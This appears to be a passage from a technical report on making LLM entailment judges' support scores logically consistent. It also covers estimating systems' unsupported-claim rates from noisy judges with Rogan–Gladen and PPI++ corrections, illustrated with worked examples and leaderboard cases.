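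In real documents the order branches, because a paragraph contains several sentences that have no order among themselves. The chain algorithm doesn't handle branching, but general solvers do. Liu and Ding timed one on 1,689 sets of candidates. The median time was 0.36 milliseconds, and the largest set, with 3,885 candidates, took 221 milliseconds.

Developers also use isotonic regression for a different task, calibrating a judge, where it fits a single increasing function from scores to probabilities using labelled examples. This function can't correct the scores of a sentence and its paragraph if they are in the wrong order, because it never reverses two scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves the related result that recalibrating with a strictly increasing function never changes which of several answers scores highest.

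### Closer scores, but not always better verdicts

If the true values obey the order rules, projecting the judge's scores never increases their total squared distance from those values. Let s be the judge's scores, p the projected scores and t the true values, which may be probabilities or labels of 0 and 1.

The average of two ordered lists is also ordered, so for any ε between 0 and 1 the list p + ε(t − p) obeys the rule. Since p is the ordered list nearest to s, moving from p towards t can't bring us closer to s:

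‖s − p‖² ≤ ‖s − p − ε(t − p)‖²

Expanding the right side and letting ε shrink to zero gives (s − p)·(t − p) ≤ 0. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) uses the same inequality in repairing models' confidence scores. It follows that

‖s − t‖² = ‖s − p‖² + ‖p − t‖² − 2(s − p)·(t − p) ≥ ‖s − p‖² + ‖p − t‖²

The squared distance to the truth therefore falls by at least ‖s − p‖², the sum of the squared changes. In the example, two scores moved by 0.075 each, so the squared distance falls by at least 0.011.

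This guarantee doesn't extend to verdicts. Suppose the developer accepts a claim when the score is at least 0.6. Before projection the judge accepts the claim based on the sentence and the document but not the paragraph. After projection it accepts all three. The table shows the result for every truth that obeys the order:

| What supports the claim | Squared error before | Squared error after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
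|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, paragraph and document | 0.333 | 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Paragraph and document | 0.733 | 0.571 | 2 | 1 |
| Document only | 0.833 | 0.821 | 1 | 2 |
| None of them | 1.433 | 1.421 | 2 | 3 |

The squared error falls in every row, but the number of wrong verdicts rises in two of them. Projection changed only the paragraph's verdict, so whether it helped depends on whether the paragraph actually supports the claim, which we can't determine from the scores. If the evidence is split between two paragraphs, only the document supports the claim, and the sentence's high score wrongly changes the paragraph's verdict to "supported".

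Projection can also make an individual score less accurate while reducing the total error. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from election forecasting. A model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection moves both to 0.45. If the true chances are 0.40 and 0.30, the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025, but the first forecast, which was exactly right, is now off by 0.05.

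### Deduction gained more than smoothing

Liu and Ding measured the benefit of both methods on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries paired with Wikipedia pages where people marked the passages that answer them. A candidate counted as containing evidence if it included a whole marked passage, so the labels obeyed the containment rule by definition. The verifier returned this label, so it was never wrong.

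The main test covered 7,830 documents and 4.36 million candidates, of which only 1.7% contained an answer. Three versions of a small language model predicted each label before the verifier revealed it. One received only the text, one also received general statistics about earlier results, and one also received the results for candidates inside or around the current one. Their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), were 0.0277, 0.0280 and 0.0115, respectively.

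Almost all of the improvement between the last two came from deduction, which accounted for 0.0161, while better predictions for candidates that deduction couldn't settle accounted for 0.0005. Learned predictions contributed more on the clinical trial reports, where a simpler predictor's error on unsettled candidates fell from 0.114 to 0.045 once it used the results for overlapping candidates and other information about earlier checks.

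Projection by itself did little. On 600 Natural Questions documents, it lowered the Brier score of a simple predictor from 0.0087 to 0.0085. The proof guarantees that projection can't raise the score over all the candidates in a document together, but it doesn't cover a selection of them. On the 48,126 candidates that earlier checks hadn't settled when their turn came, the score rose from 0.0228 to 0.0230.

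We should expect a small gain from projection because it only rearranges information already in the scores, whereas a verified label adds new information. When Liu and Ding used the revealed labels to update the projection after every check, the overall Brier score fell to 0.0031. On the unsettled candidates, however, it was 0.0225, hardly better than without projection.

Deductions that spread upward from an accepted passage were the most valuable. On the clinical trial reports, when the shortest candidates were checked first, deduction settled only 11% of the predictions, but an error measure that gives equal weight to candidates with and without evidence fell from 0.278 to 0.018. Checking the longest first settled 82% but lowered the error only to 0.274, because nearly all of those deductions were rejections, most of which the predictor had already predicted.

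### Searching for a consistent set of verdicts

Some rules don't fit a simple order, such as the rule that a source can't support two claims that contradict each other. A developer can handle these with integer programming. Each claim gets a variable x, which is 1 if the system accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it, and the rules become inequalities:

| Rule | Constraint |
|---|---|
| A entails B | x(A) ≤ x(B) |
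| A and B contradict each other | x(A) + x(B) ≤ 1 |
| If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C | x(A→B) + x(B→C) − x(A→C) ≤ 1 |

In the last row, the verdicts are about whether one text entails another. A solver then finds the values that obey every rule and agree best with the judge, usually giving confident verdicts more weight. Weighted satisfiability is a more flexible version in which the solver may break a rule but incurs a penalty. The general problem is NP-hard and, according to *A Survey on State-of-the-art Techniques for Knowledge Graphs Construction and Challenges ahead* (2021), becomes intractable as the number of statements grows. Scale is less of a problem for a single response with a few dozen claims.

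*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) used weighted satisfiability to correct a question-answering model. An NLI model estimated which answers entailed or contradicted each other. The method then scored every possible set of verdicts on the answers by multiplying the odds, p/(1 − p), of each accepted answer with probability p by a factor of 1 − q for each broken relation that the NLI model had reported with confidence q.

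Suppose a judge gives 0.70 to "the factory closed in May" and 0.40 to "the factory closed", and the NLI model is 95% sure that the first claim entails the second. These are the scores of the four possible sets of verdicts:

| "Closed in May" | "Closed" | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reject | 2.33 × 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Accept | Accept | 2.33 × 0.67 | 1.56 |
| Reject | Reject | 1 | 1.00 |
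| Reject | Accept | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The solver accepts both claims. If the judge had given "the factory closed" only 0.10, accepting both would score 0.26 and the solver would reject both. The solver keeps the more confident verdict, which helps only if the judge's confidence is a good guide to which verdict is wrong, and for many judges it is a weak guide.

In a test on yes-or-no questions about animals and other things, this method raised one model's F1 score from 0.831 to 0.914. When a fixed set of rules collected by people replaced the estimated relations, the score rose from 0.831 to only 0.862. Some of those rules may have been too rigid. *GLUECons* (Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of tasks with logical rules, describes the same collection and gives the example that being a bird implies being able to fly, which is false for penguins.

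The solver can also reject a sound claim because the judge makes mistakes about its consequences. Suppose a claim with a probability of 0.90 entails ten other statements, and the judge wrongly and confidently rejects two of them. If the NLI model gives each relation a probability of 0.90, keeping the claim scores 9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 1 for dropping it, so the solver drops the claim even though the judge accepted eight of its ten consequences. Mitchell and colleagues reduced this problem by giving extra credit to relations in which both statements are accepted, which consistently improved their results.

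Enforcing perfect consistency can make verdicts less accurate. *Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency* (2024) applied integer programming to language models' verdicts about the order of events in medical notes. The verdicts became 100% consistent, but F1 fell slightly in one setting and by 0.066 in another. The solver gave a weight of 1 to every relation the model had chosen and 0.2 to every other relation. These weights did not distinguish confident verdicts from doubtful ones, so the solver could only change as few verdicts as possible.

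The guarantee for isotonic projection doesn't hold for whole numbers either. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) proves it for scores that rate robots' actions from 1 to 5, then notes that rounding the projected scores can add error. It suggests finding the nearest ordered list of whole numbers directly, and states that this preserves the guarantee. Scores of 3, 3 and 2 are a counterexample. The nearest ordered list of whole numbers is 3, 3, 3, and if the true scores are all 1, the squared distance to the truth rises from 9 to 12. Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. If a judge accepts a claim based on the sentence and the paragraph but not the document, the smallest correction is to accept it for all three, which adds a third error if none of them supports it.

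### Training with a penalty for broken rules

A developer can also add a penalty for broken rules to the loss that a model minimizes in training. For a chain of k claims ordered from strongest to weakest, with scores p₁, …, pₖ, Yuan and colleagues used the average amount by which neighbouring scores are out of order:

penalty = [max(0, p₁ − p₂) + … + max(0, pₖ₋₁ − pₖ)] / (k − 1)

The scores 0.70, 0.55 and 0.80 have a penalty of (0.15 + 0)/2 = 0.075. The penalty can't be the only goal, because a model could reduce it to zero by giving every claim the same score. The full loss therefore gave about equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original scores.

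An older approach adds examples to the training data. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2020 method by Asai and Hajishirzi that combines pairs of questions. If a tsunami makes wood more moist, and moister wood means more weathering, the method adds a third question about whether a tsunami leads to more weathering. It also penalizes inconsistent answers during training.

Yuan and colleagues tested their penalty on forecasts of real events. GPT-5.1 first searched the news and gave a probability for each question and for several related ones. A smaller model, trained with the penalty, then read all the related forecasts with the reasoning behind them and revised each probability. The test had 1,587 questions. The table compares the results with the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements:

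| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in order violations |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic projection and similar rules | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained model, no consistency penalty | −9.7% | −37% |
| Trained model, no access to reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

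The projection also enforced the rule that certain probabilities must add up to 1, so its gain doesn't come from order rules alone. Even so, asking the same question ten times and averaging the answers improved accuracy more than making the forecasts perfectly consistent did.

The penalty made the trained model more consistent but didn't significantly change its accuracy, as measured by Brier score. Most of the accuracy came from reading the reasoning, which can show that one forecast rests on better evidence than another. An entailment judge's written reasons could help in a similar way, but they may be unreliable. In the test of legal citations, for example, GPT-5 invented quotations.

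Training also can't guarantee that a model will follow the rules on new examples, as Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues point out. A developer who needs perfect consistency still has to correct the scores afterwards.

### How one mistake spreads when the verifier can be wrong

Liu and Ding assume that the verifier is never wrong, and state that the effect of a noisy or model-based one "remains open". An entailment judge is a noisy verifier, and hard deduction can multiply its errors. If the judge wrongly marks a claim as supported by one sentence, deduction also marks it as supported by the paragraph, section and document containing that sentence, without running the checks that could expose the mistake.

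An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A document has 5 paragraphs of 4 sentences each, which gives 26 texts to judge: 20 sentences, 5 paragraphs and the whole document. The judge has a 5% chance of accepting each unsupported text and a 10% chance of rejecting each supported one, and its errors are independent.

Suppose first that nothing in the document supports the claim. If the judge reads the document directly, it wrongly accepts the claim 5% of the time. If the system instead starts with the sentences and deduces upward, it rejects the document only if the judge rejects all 26 texts. This happens with probability 0.95²⁶, or about 26%, so the system wrongly accepts the claim about 74% of the time.

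Now suppose one sentence supports the claim. If the judge starts with the document and deduces downward, it finds that sentence only if it accepts the document, the paragraph and the sentence in turn. The chance of this is 0.9³, or about 73%.

| Method | Unsupported claim accepted for the document | Supporting sentence missed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every text separately | 5% | 10% |
| Deduce upward from sentences | 74% | 10% |
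| Deduce downward from the document | 5% | 27% |

A judge's errors on overlapping texts are probably correlated, which would make both effects smaller. But the danger is greatest in the upward direction, where deduction gained the most with a perfect verifier. Starting with the document is safer if false acceptances are the main concern, and it takes fewer judgments when most claims are unsupported, because one rejection settles all 26 texts.

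Isotonic projection averages an isolated high score with the lower scores that conflict with it. If the sentence scores 0.95 and the paragraph and document score 0.10 each, hard deduction accepts the claim for all three texts. Projection gives all three the average, 0.38, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects them. The scores would be the same whether the judge misread the sentence or correctly found support there and overlooked it in the longer texts. Rejecting the claim is right in the first case but wrong in the second, and the second is plausible because judges tend to be less accurate on longer sources.

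A compromise is to treat verified labels as strong evidence instead of certainties. The updated projection that Liu and Ding tested does this by minimizing the squared distance to both the verified labels and the original predictions, and it gives each prediction a hundredth of the weight of a label. At that weight the result is close to hard deduction, with one accepted sentence raising the scores of a paragraph and a document from 0.10 to about 0.97. A developer with a noisy judge could give the judge's verdicts less weight, based on error rates measured on a calibration set, but the study didn't test this.

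### Tests with noisy judges

Few published tests apply order rules to the support scores of a noisy entailment judge. The forecasting, question-answering and clinical tests described earlier all used imperfect models, but none checked whether a source supported related claims. Two other studies come closer to doing this.

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) combines a model's verdicts about claims and retrieved passages into one set of probabilities. Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true and each passage with 0.99, and each entailment or contradiction the model reports shifts these probabilities. In one example, a passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, which lowers the claim's probability to 0.32. If a third passage contradicts the second, the claim's probability rises to 0.59.

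They tested three versions on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, using passages from Wikipedia and human labels for each claim. The table gives F1 scores with two models as the source of the verdicts:

| Relations used | Llama 3.1 70B | Small NLI classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim with the passages retrieved for it | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Each claim with every passage | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| The same, plus passages with each other | 0.83 | 0.53 |

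Extra comparisons helped Llama, the stronger model, but hurt the small classifier. With every passage included, the system marked 16 claims per biography as contradicted when it used the classifier's verdicts, compared with 2 when it used Llama's. More comparisons give a weak judge more chances to report a false contradiction, and the joint calculation spreads its mistakes. Llama gained from having more evidence for each claim. Checking the passages against each other added nothing, because most of the relations found were between passages that said the same thing. The test didn't include relations between claims, so it doesn't show whether the weaker-claim rule would help.

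In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) translate a written security requirement into a logical formula. For "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", the candidates range from a strict formula, which demands certificates from both sides and a signed token, to a loose one that accepts any valid credentials. A program, rather than the language model, orders the candidates by proving which formulas entail which. The search starts from strict formulas that guarantee the requirement and moves towards looser ones. At each step, the language model judges whether the extra cases that the looser formula allows still meet the requirement.

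In this design, a wrong rejection stops the search early and leaves a formula that is stricter than necessary, while only a wrong acceptance can produce an unsafe one. The method chose a safe formula in all 20 cases that experts reviewed. When the same language model judged each candidate separately, without using the order, the result was unsafe in 25% of the cases, and in another 30% the model rejected every candidate. In a further 152 cases, people checked only the choices that another model had flagged and confirmed three as unsafe, so they may have missed others.

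An exact order can therefore make a noisy judge safer if the search begins where a false acceptance does the least harm. But 20 cases is a small sample, and logical formulas have a provable order that claims in ordinary language often lack.

### Errors that consistency can't remove

Order rules can only correct errors that put scores in conflict. They work best when one score is wrong and its neighbours are right. For example, if a judge wrongly rejects a claim when given a paragraph, but correctly accepts it when given a sentence from that paragraph and when given the whole document, either projection or a constrained search will probably correct the paragraph's score.

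Projection helps less when the judge's errors on the two claims are correlated. Suppose the claims have the same true score, and the judge's errors average zero, have equal variance and are as likely to put the scores in the wrong order as in the right one. If the correlation between the errors is ρ, projection removes on average (1 − ρ)/4 of the total squared error. It removes 25% when the errors are independent, 15% at a correlation of 0.39, which Kohli found between different models, and 2.5% at a correlation of 0.9. The correlation is likely to be towards the high end when one judge reads two versions of nearly the same claim. If the true scores are far apart, the gain is smaller still, because the judge rarely puts them in the wrong order.

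Projection replaces each group of scores with the group's average, so the overall average stays the same and any average bias in the judge remains. If the scores were 0.10 too high on average before projection, they are still 0.10 too high on average afterwards.

The methods that correct scores cannot help when the scores are wrong but already obey the order rules. This may happen when a judge relies on what it learned in training, or when it accepts both a careful claim and an overstated one. Finding such errors requires information from outside the scores, such as human labels.

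## Estimating a system's error rate from a noisy judge

A developer comparing two systems usually wants to know what share of each system's responses the source doesn't support. The simplest estimate is the share that a judge flags. This judged rate can be far from the true rate, even if the judge's scores are perfectly consistent. A developer who has measured the judge's error rates against human labels can correct the judged rate, but the correction can also be wrong.

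### From the true rate to the judged rate

Let π be the base rate, a the judge's false acceptance rate and r its false rejection rate. The judge flags a share 1 − a of the unsupported responses and a share r of the supported ones, so the expected judged rate p is

p = π(1 − a) + (1 − π)r = r + Jπ

where J = 1 − a − r is Youden's J.

On RAGTruth, the false acceptance and false rejection rates that Liu and colleagues measured were 31.5% and 3.2% for pplx and 5.9% and 28.8% for gpt-6-sol, so both judges have a J of 0.653. Suppose both judge a system that gives unsupported responses 10% of the time:

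pplx: 0.032 + 0.653 × 0.10 = 0.097

gpt-6-sol: 0.288 + 0.653 × 0.10 = 0.353

One judge reports 9.7% and the other 35.3%. The same formula gives the judged rates for other systems:

| True unsupported rate | pplx reports | gpt-6-sol reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | 28.8% |
| 5% | 6.5% | 32.1% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 35.3% |
| 20% | 16.3% | 41.9% |
| 40% | 29.3% | 54.9% |

Pplx's judged rate is nearly right when the true rate is 10% only because its errors nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 responses, it misses about 32 of the 100 unsupported ones and wrongly flags about 29 of the 900 supported ones. A judged rate is correct only when the true rate π equals r/(a + r), which is 9.2% for pplx and 83% for gpt-6-sol. The judged rate is too high for systems whose true rate is below that value and too low for systems above it.

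Both judges also understate improvements. If a developer halves a system's unsupported rate from 20% to 10%, the measured rate falls by 40% with pplx as the judge and by only 16% with gpt-6-sol.

### Inverting the formula

Solving the formula for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

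estimated π = (p − r) / J

For the two judges, (0.097 − 0.032)/0.653 and (0.353 − 0.288)/0.653 both return to 10%.

The formula can give an error rate below 0% or above 100%. If gpt-6-sol flagged only 27% of a system's responses, for example, the estimate would be −2.8%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the judge's error rates on this system differ from the ones in the formula.

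### How uncertain the corrected rate is

In practice the developer has to estimate a and r from a calibration set, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. Written for the unsupported rate, it is

variance ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + π²·a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − π)²·r(1 − r)/m₂ ] / J²

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge has labelled, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of unsupported and supported examples in the calibration set. Running the judge on more responses shrinks only the term with n. Dividing by J² multiplies the variance by 1.2 when J is 0.9, by 4 when J is 0.5 and by 100 when J is 0.1, so reaching the same precision with a weak judge takes far more data.

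Two judges with the same J can produce corrected rates with different standard errors. Suppose the true rate of unsupported responses is 10%, each judge has labelled 2,000 responses, and people have labelled another 200 chosen at random, of which 20 are unsupported. The standard error of the corrected rate is 2.6 percentage points for pplx and 5.0 for gpt-6-sol. The error is larger for gpt-6-sol because it often rejects supported responses, which make up 90% of the total.

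In this example, correction makes pplx's estimate worse. The raw figure is 0.3 points too low, with a standard error of 0.7. Epidemiologists have known about this problem since at least 2003, when Matthias Greiner showed that the corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. But a developer can't tell in advance whether a judge's errors will cancel, and with gpt-6-sol the raw figure would be off by 25 points.

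To turn the variance into a 95% confidence interval, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each group of calibration examples, and adjust the judged rate similarly. This keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when the calibration set is small. They also shift the interval's centre slightly.

In simulations, the judge had the same error rates as the invented one at the start of this report, 30% and 10%. With 1,000 judged responses and 200 calibration examples, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval that ignored judge error almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

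A better mix of calibration examples can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten examples of each kind first, to get rough error rates, and then collecting the rest in the ratio

m₁/m₂ ≈ p/(1 − p) × √(a/r)

For pplx in the example above, this gives about 50 unsupported and 150 supported examples, which lowers the standard error from 2.6 to 2.4 points. The developer needs a pool of labelled examples to choose from, because nobody knows which responses are unsupported until people have checked them. Using the judge's verdicts to pick examples would distort the measured error rates unless the developer reweighted the sample.

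### Are the judge's verdicts worth using?

If people have to label 200 responses anyway, the developer could simply report the share those people labeled unsupported. At a true rate of 10%, the standard error of that share would be 2.1 percentage points, which is smaller than the standard error of the corrected estimate from either judge.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal and it can label an unlimited number of responses, J must be at least 0.71 when half of the responses are unsupported. Their condition implies that J must be at least 0.86, a balanced accuracy of 93%, when 10% are unsupported. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition at any true rate, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

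But the Rogan–Gladen estimator wastes information when the 200 responses are a random sample of the system's output. It uses them only to measure the judge, although they also show directly how often the system goes wrong. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. Its refined version, PPI++, estimates the unsupported rate as

estimated π = h + λ(p − q)

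where h is the share of the sample that people labelled unsupported, q is the share of the same sample that the judge flagged, and p is the share that the judge flagged in the larger set.

Suppose people find 11% of the sample unsupported, while the judge flags 10.5% of the sample and 9.7% of the larger set. The judge's figures suggest that the sample has a slightly higher share of unsupported responses than the larger set, so the estimate should be lower than 11%. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 11 + 0.6 × (9.7 − 10.5), or about 10.5%.

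The original method always uses λ = 1. PPI++ chooses the value that minimizes the variance, which is about 0.67 for pplx in our example and 0.26 for gpt-6-sol when the larger set is very large. As J falls towards zero, so does λ, and the estimate becomes the human figure. A useless judge therefore does little harm, whereas under Rogan–Gladen it makes the variance explode. These are the standard errors for a true rate of 10%, with 200 human labels and 2,000 further verdicts:

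| Method | pplx | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.6 points | 5.0 points |
| PPI++ | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |

### Reusing a calibration set

PPI++ needs human labels for each system it measures. A developer who tests a new model every week would rather label one calibration set and keep using it. Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this, even if the new model's true rate of unsupported responses differs from the calibration set's, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

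Suppose a developer calibrates pplx on responses of which 35% are unsupported, as in RAGTruth, and then applies it to a system with a true rate of 10%. Pplx flags 26.1% of the calibration responses, 8.9 points too low. The original version of prediction-powered inference adds these 8.9 points to the new system's judged rate of 9.7%, giving 18.7% after rounding, nearly twice the true rate. Rogan–Gladen still gives 10%, because it takes only a and r from the calibration set.

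A judge's error rates often don't stay the same, however. As described earlier, judges tend to accept errors in copied text and reject accurate paraphrases. Take the invented judge from that discussion, which accepts 50% of a copying system's unsupported claims and rejects 4% of its supported ones, while the rates for a paraphrasing system are 10% and 20%. This time the copier is the worse system:

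| | Copier | Paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| True unsupported rate | 30% | 20% |
| Judged rate | 18% | 34% |
| Corrected with the copier's error rates | 30% | 65% |
| Corrected with the paraphraser's error rates | −3% | 20% |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 30% | 20% |

With either shared calibration set, the better system looks much worse.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The task was to decide whether answers were correct, rather than whether a source supported them, but the statistics are the same. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. These are the estimates of its lead, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

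| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Shared calibration put the wrong model ahead by 22 to 33 points, with intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and Gemma 4, also acting as a judge, had 0.18 and 0.53.

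The error began in the raw verdicts. When two systems share a calibration set, r cancels out of the comparison:

difference in estimated π = (p₁ − p₂) / J

Shared calibration therefore cannot change which system looks better. It only divides the raw difference by J, so if the raw difference favors the wrong system, calibration makes that system's apparent lead larger. In Fiedler's biology results, dividing the raw differences by the judges' J values on Qwen's answers gives almost exactly the corrected differences.

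Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference in J between systems, with confidence intervals. This check would have given a warning in biology, where the difference in J was clearly not zero, but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference included zero. The two models' true accuracies in mathematics differed by only 0.3 points, yet shared calibration put Qwen ahead by 5.7 or 8.9 points, and both intervals excluded zero. The check also requires human labels for each system, which removes part of the saving from shared calibration.

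In biology, PPI++ estimated a gap in the right direction but about three times too large, and one of the two intervals in the table excludes the true value. PPI++ relies mostly on the human-labelled sample when the judge is poor, so an unrepresentative sample could explain the error.

The findings of Lee and colleagues and of Fiedler are compatible. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the base rate changes but not when the judge's error rates change, while the original form of prediction-powered inference can fail after either change. Because an entailment judge's errors depend on how a system writes, a separate random sample of labels for each system is much safer than a shared calibration set. If separate labels are too expensive, the developer should at least check a few dozen of each system's flagged and accepted claims before trusting a ranking.

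### Wrong rates and wrong rankings in practice

Godbole and Jia give the most direct evidence on how these problems affect judges of source support. On their interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo and a small MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo underestimated the best system's unsupported rate by 12.3 points, while MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2. A benchmark builder might therefore conclude that the task was nearly solved or far from solved, depending on which judge they used.

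For whole summaries, these misestimates grew to 18.3 points for GPT-4-turbo and 21.2 for MiniCheck. Across all systems, the errors were about twice as large for whole summaries as for single claims.

Godbole and Jia also checked rankings on eight datasets with at least six systems each. For every pair of systems, they checked whether the judge's verdicts and the human labels agreed on whether there was a statistically significant difference. GPT-4-turbo disagreed with the human labels on 26% of pairs on average, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on 20%. In these cases, the judge either found a difference that the human labels didn't show or missed one that they did. No judge ever found one system significantly better when the human labels showed that the other was.

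This is reassuring about large reversals, but the test had little power to detect them. Most of the systems were similar and each had few labelled examples, so the human labels showed no significant difference between most pairs.

The same study tested three ways to correct a judge on RAGTruth. The researchers calibrated MiniCheck 7B on one of six systems, then estimated the unsupported rates of the other five. They repeated this with each system as the calibration set. One method was "adjusted counts", another name for the Rogan–Gladen correction. The other two changed the score at which the judge accepts a claim, either to make the judged rate match the human rate on the calibration system or to maximize balanced accuracy. The table gives the average size of the error in percentage points:

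| Texts | No correction | Adjusted counts | Threshold matched to the human rate | Threshold for best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Adjusting the counts made the estimates worse on three of the four sets. The systems shared a calibration set, so differences in the judge's error rates between systems would have caused errors. A shortage of unsupported claims also contributed. When Godbole and Jia calibrated on GPT-3.5-turbo, which had the lowest unsupported rate, they had too few unsupported claims to measure the false acceptance rate reliably, and the average error on CNN/Daily Mail summaries rose to 65.6 points. They advise against calibrating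 on the best system.

Setting the threshold so that the judge's rate matched the human rate on the calibration system helped on all four sets. This makes false acceptances and false rejections equal in number on that system, so they cancel, as they nearly do for pplx at 10%. If the judge's error rates stay fixed, the remaining error for another system is (1 − J) times the difference between the two systems' true rates. The method therefore pulls every estimate towards the calibration system's rate, but it never divides by J, so it can't produce the huge errors of adjusted counts. It works well for estimating typical rates but is a poor way to measure the difference between two systems.

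Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse everywhere. Balanced accuracy ignores the base rate, so it can favour a strict threshold that catches more unsupported claims but also rejects many supported ones. Where most claims are supported, these false rejections inflate the judged rate, as they do for gpt-6-sol.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Some well-known rankings of language models are based entirely on rates calculated from a judge's verdicts. Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, has ranked models by "hallucination rate" since 2023. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles, and Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, scores every summary between 0 and 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated. Refusals don't count toward the hallucination rate, but are reflected in a separate answer rate.

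According to DEV.co, the current judge is HHEM-2.3, a commercial version that differs from the one Vectara has released openly. Vectara chose a classifier partly because it argues that using one language model to judge another can create an "echo chamber". Its description of the leaderboard does not include HHEM's false acceptance or false rejection rate on these summaries, and the published rates are not corrected for the judge's errors.

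Hobbs and Hinson report that on 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Chance can't explain such differences, because with 7,700 summaries the 95% margin for a rate of 10% is only about 0.7 points. The judge's errors could matter much more. When Vectara introduced the current set of articles, the lowest judged rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If HHEM does better than chance, its false rejection rate can't exceed the judged rate, so it wrongly rejects at most about 3.3% of that model's sound summaries. The true hallucination rate could still be close to zero if all the flags are mistakes, or 6.6% if HHEM makes no false rejections but misses half of the bad summaries.

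HHEM may also have different error rates on other models' summaries. If newer models paraphrase more, false rejections could explain part of their higher rates. The newer models could also be adding more material that isn't in the source. Human labels for a few hundred summaries from each of several models would help separate these explanations.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard tests whether long answers are supported by a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Its developers, unlike Vectara, publish enough about their judges for readers to work out the error rates. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each decide whether a whole response is grounded, and the score is the average of the two judges' figures. Responses that don't properly address the request then count as failures.

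Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses, of which people had rated 68 as ungrounded. Their precision, recall and accuracy figures imply these error rates for the current judges and for the three models that judged the first version, here with the original prompt:

| Judge | Version | False acceptance | False rejection | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Current | 51% | 17% | 0.32 |
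| GPT-5 | Current | 32% | 27% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 85% | 1% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | First | 71% | 12% | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 72% | 21% | 0.07 |

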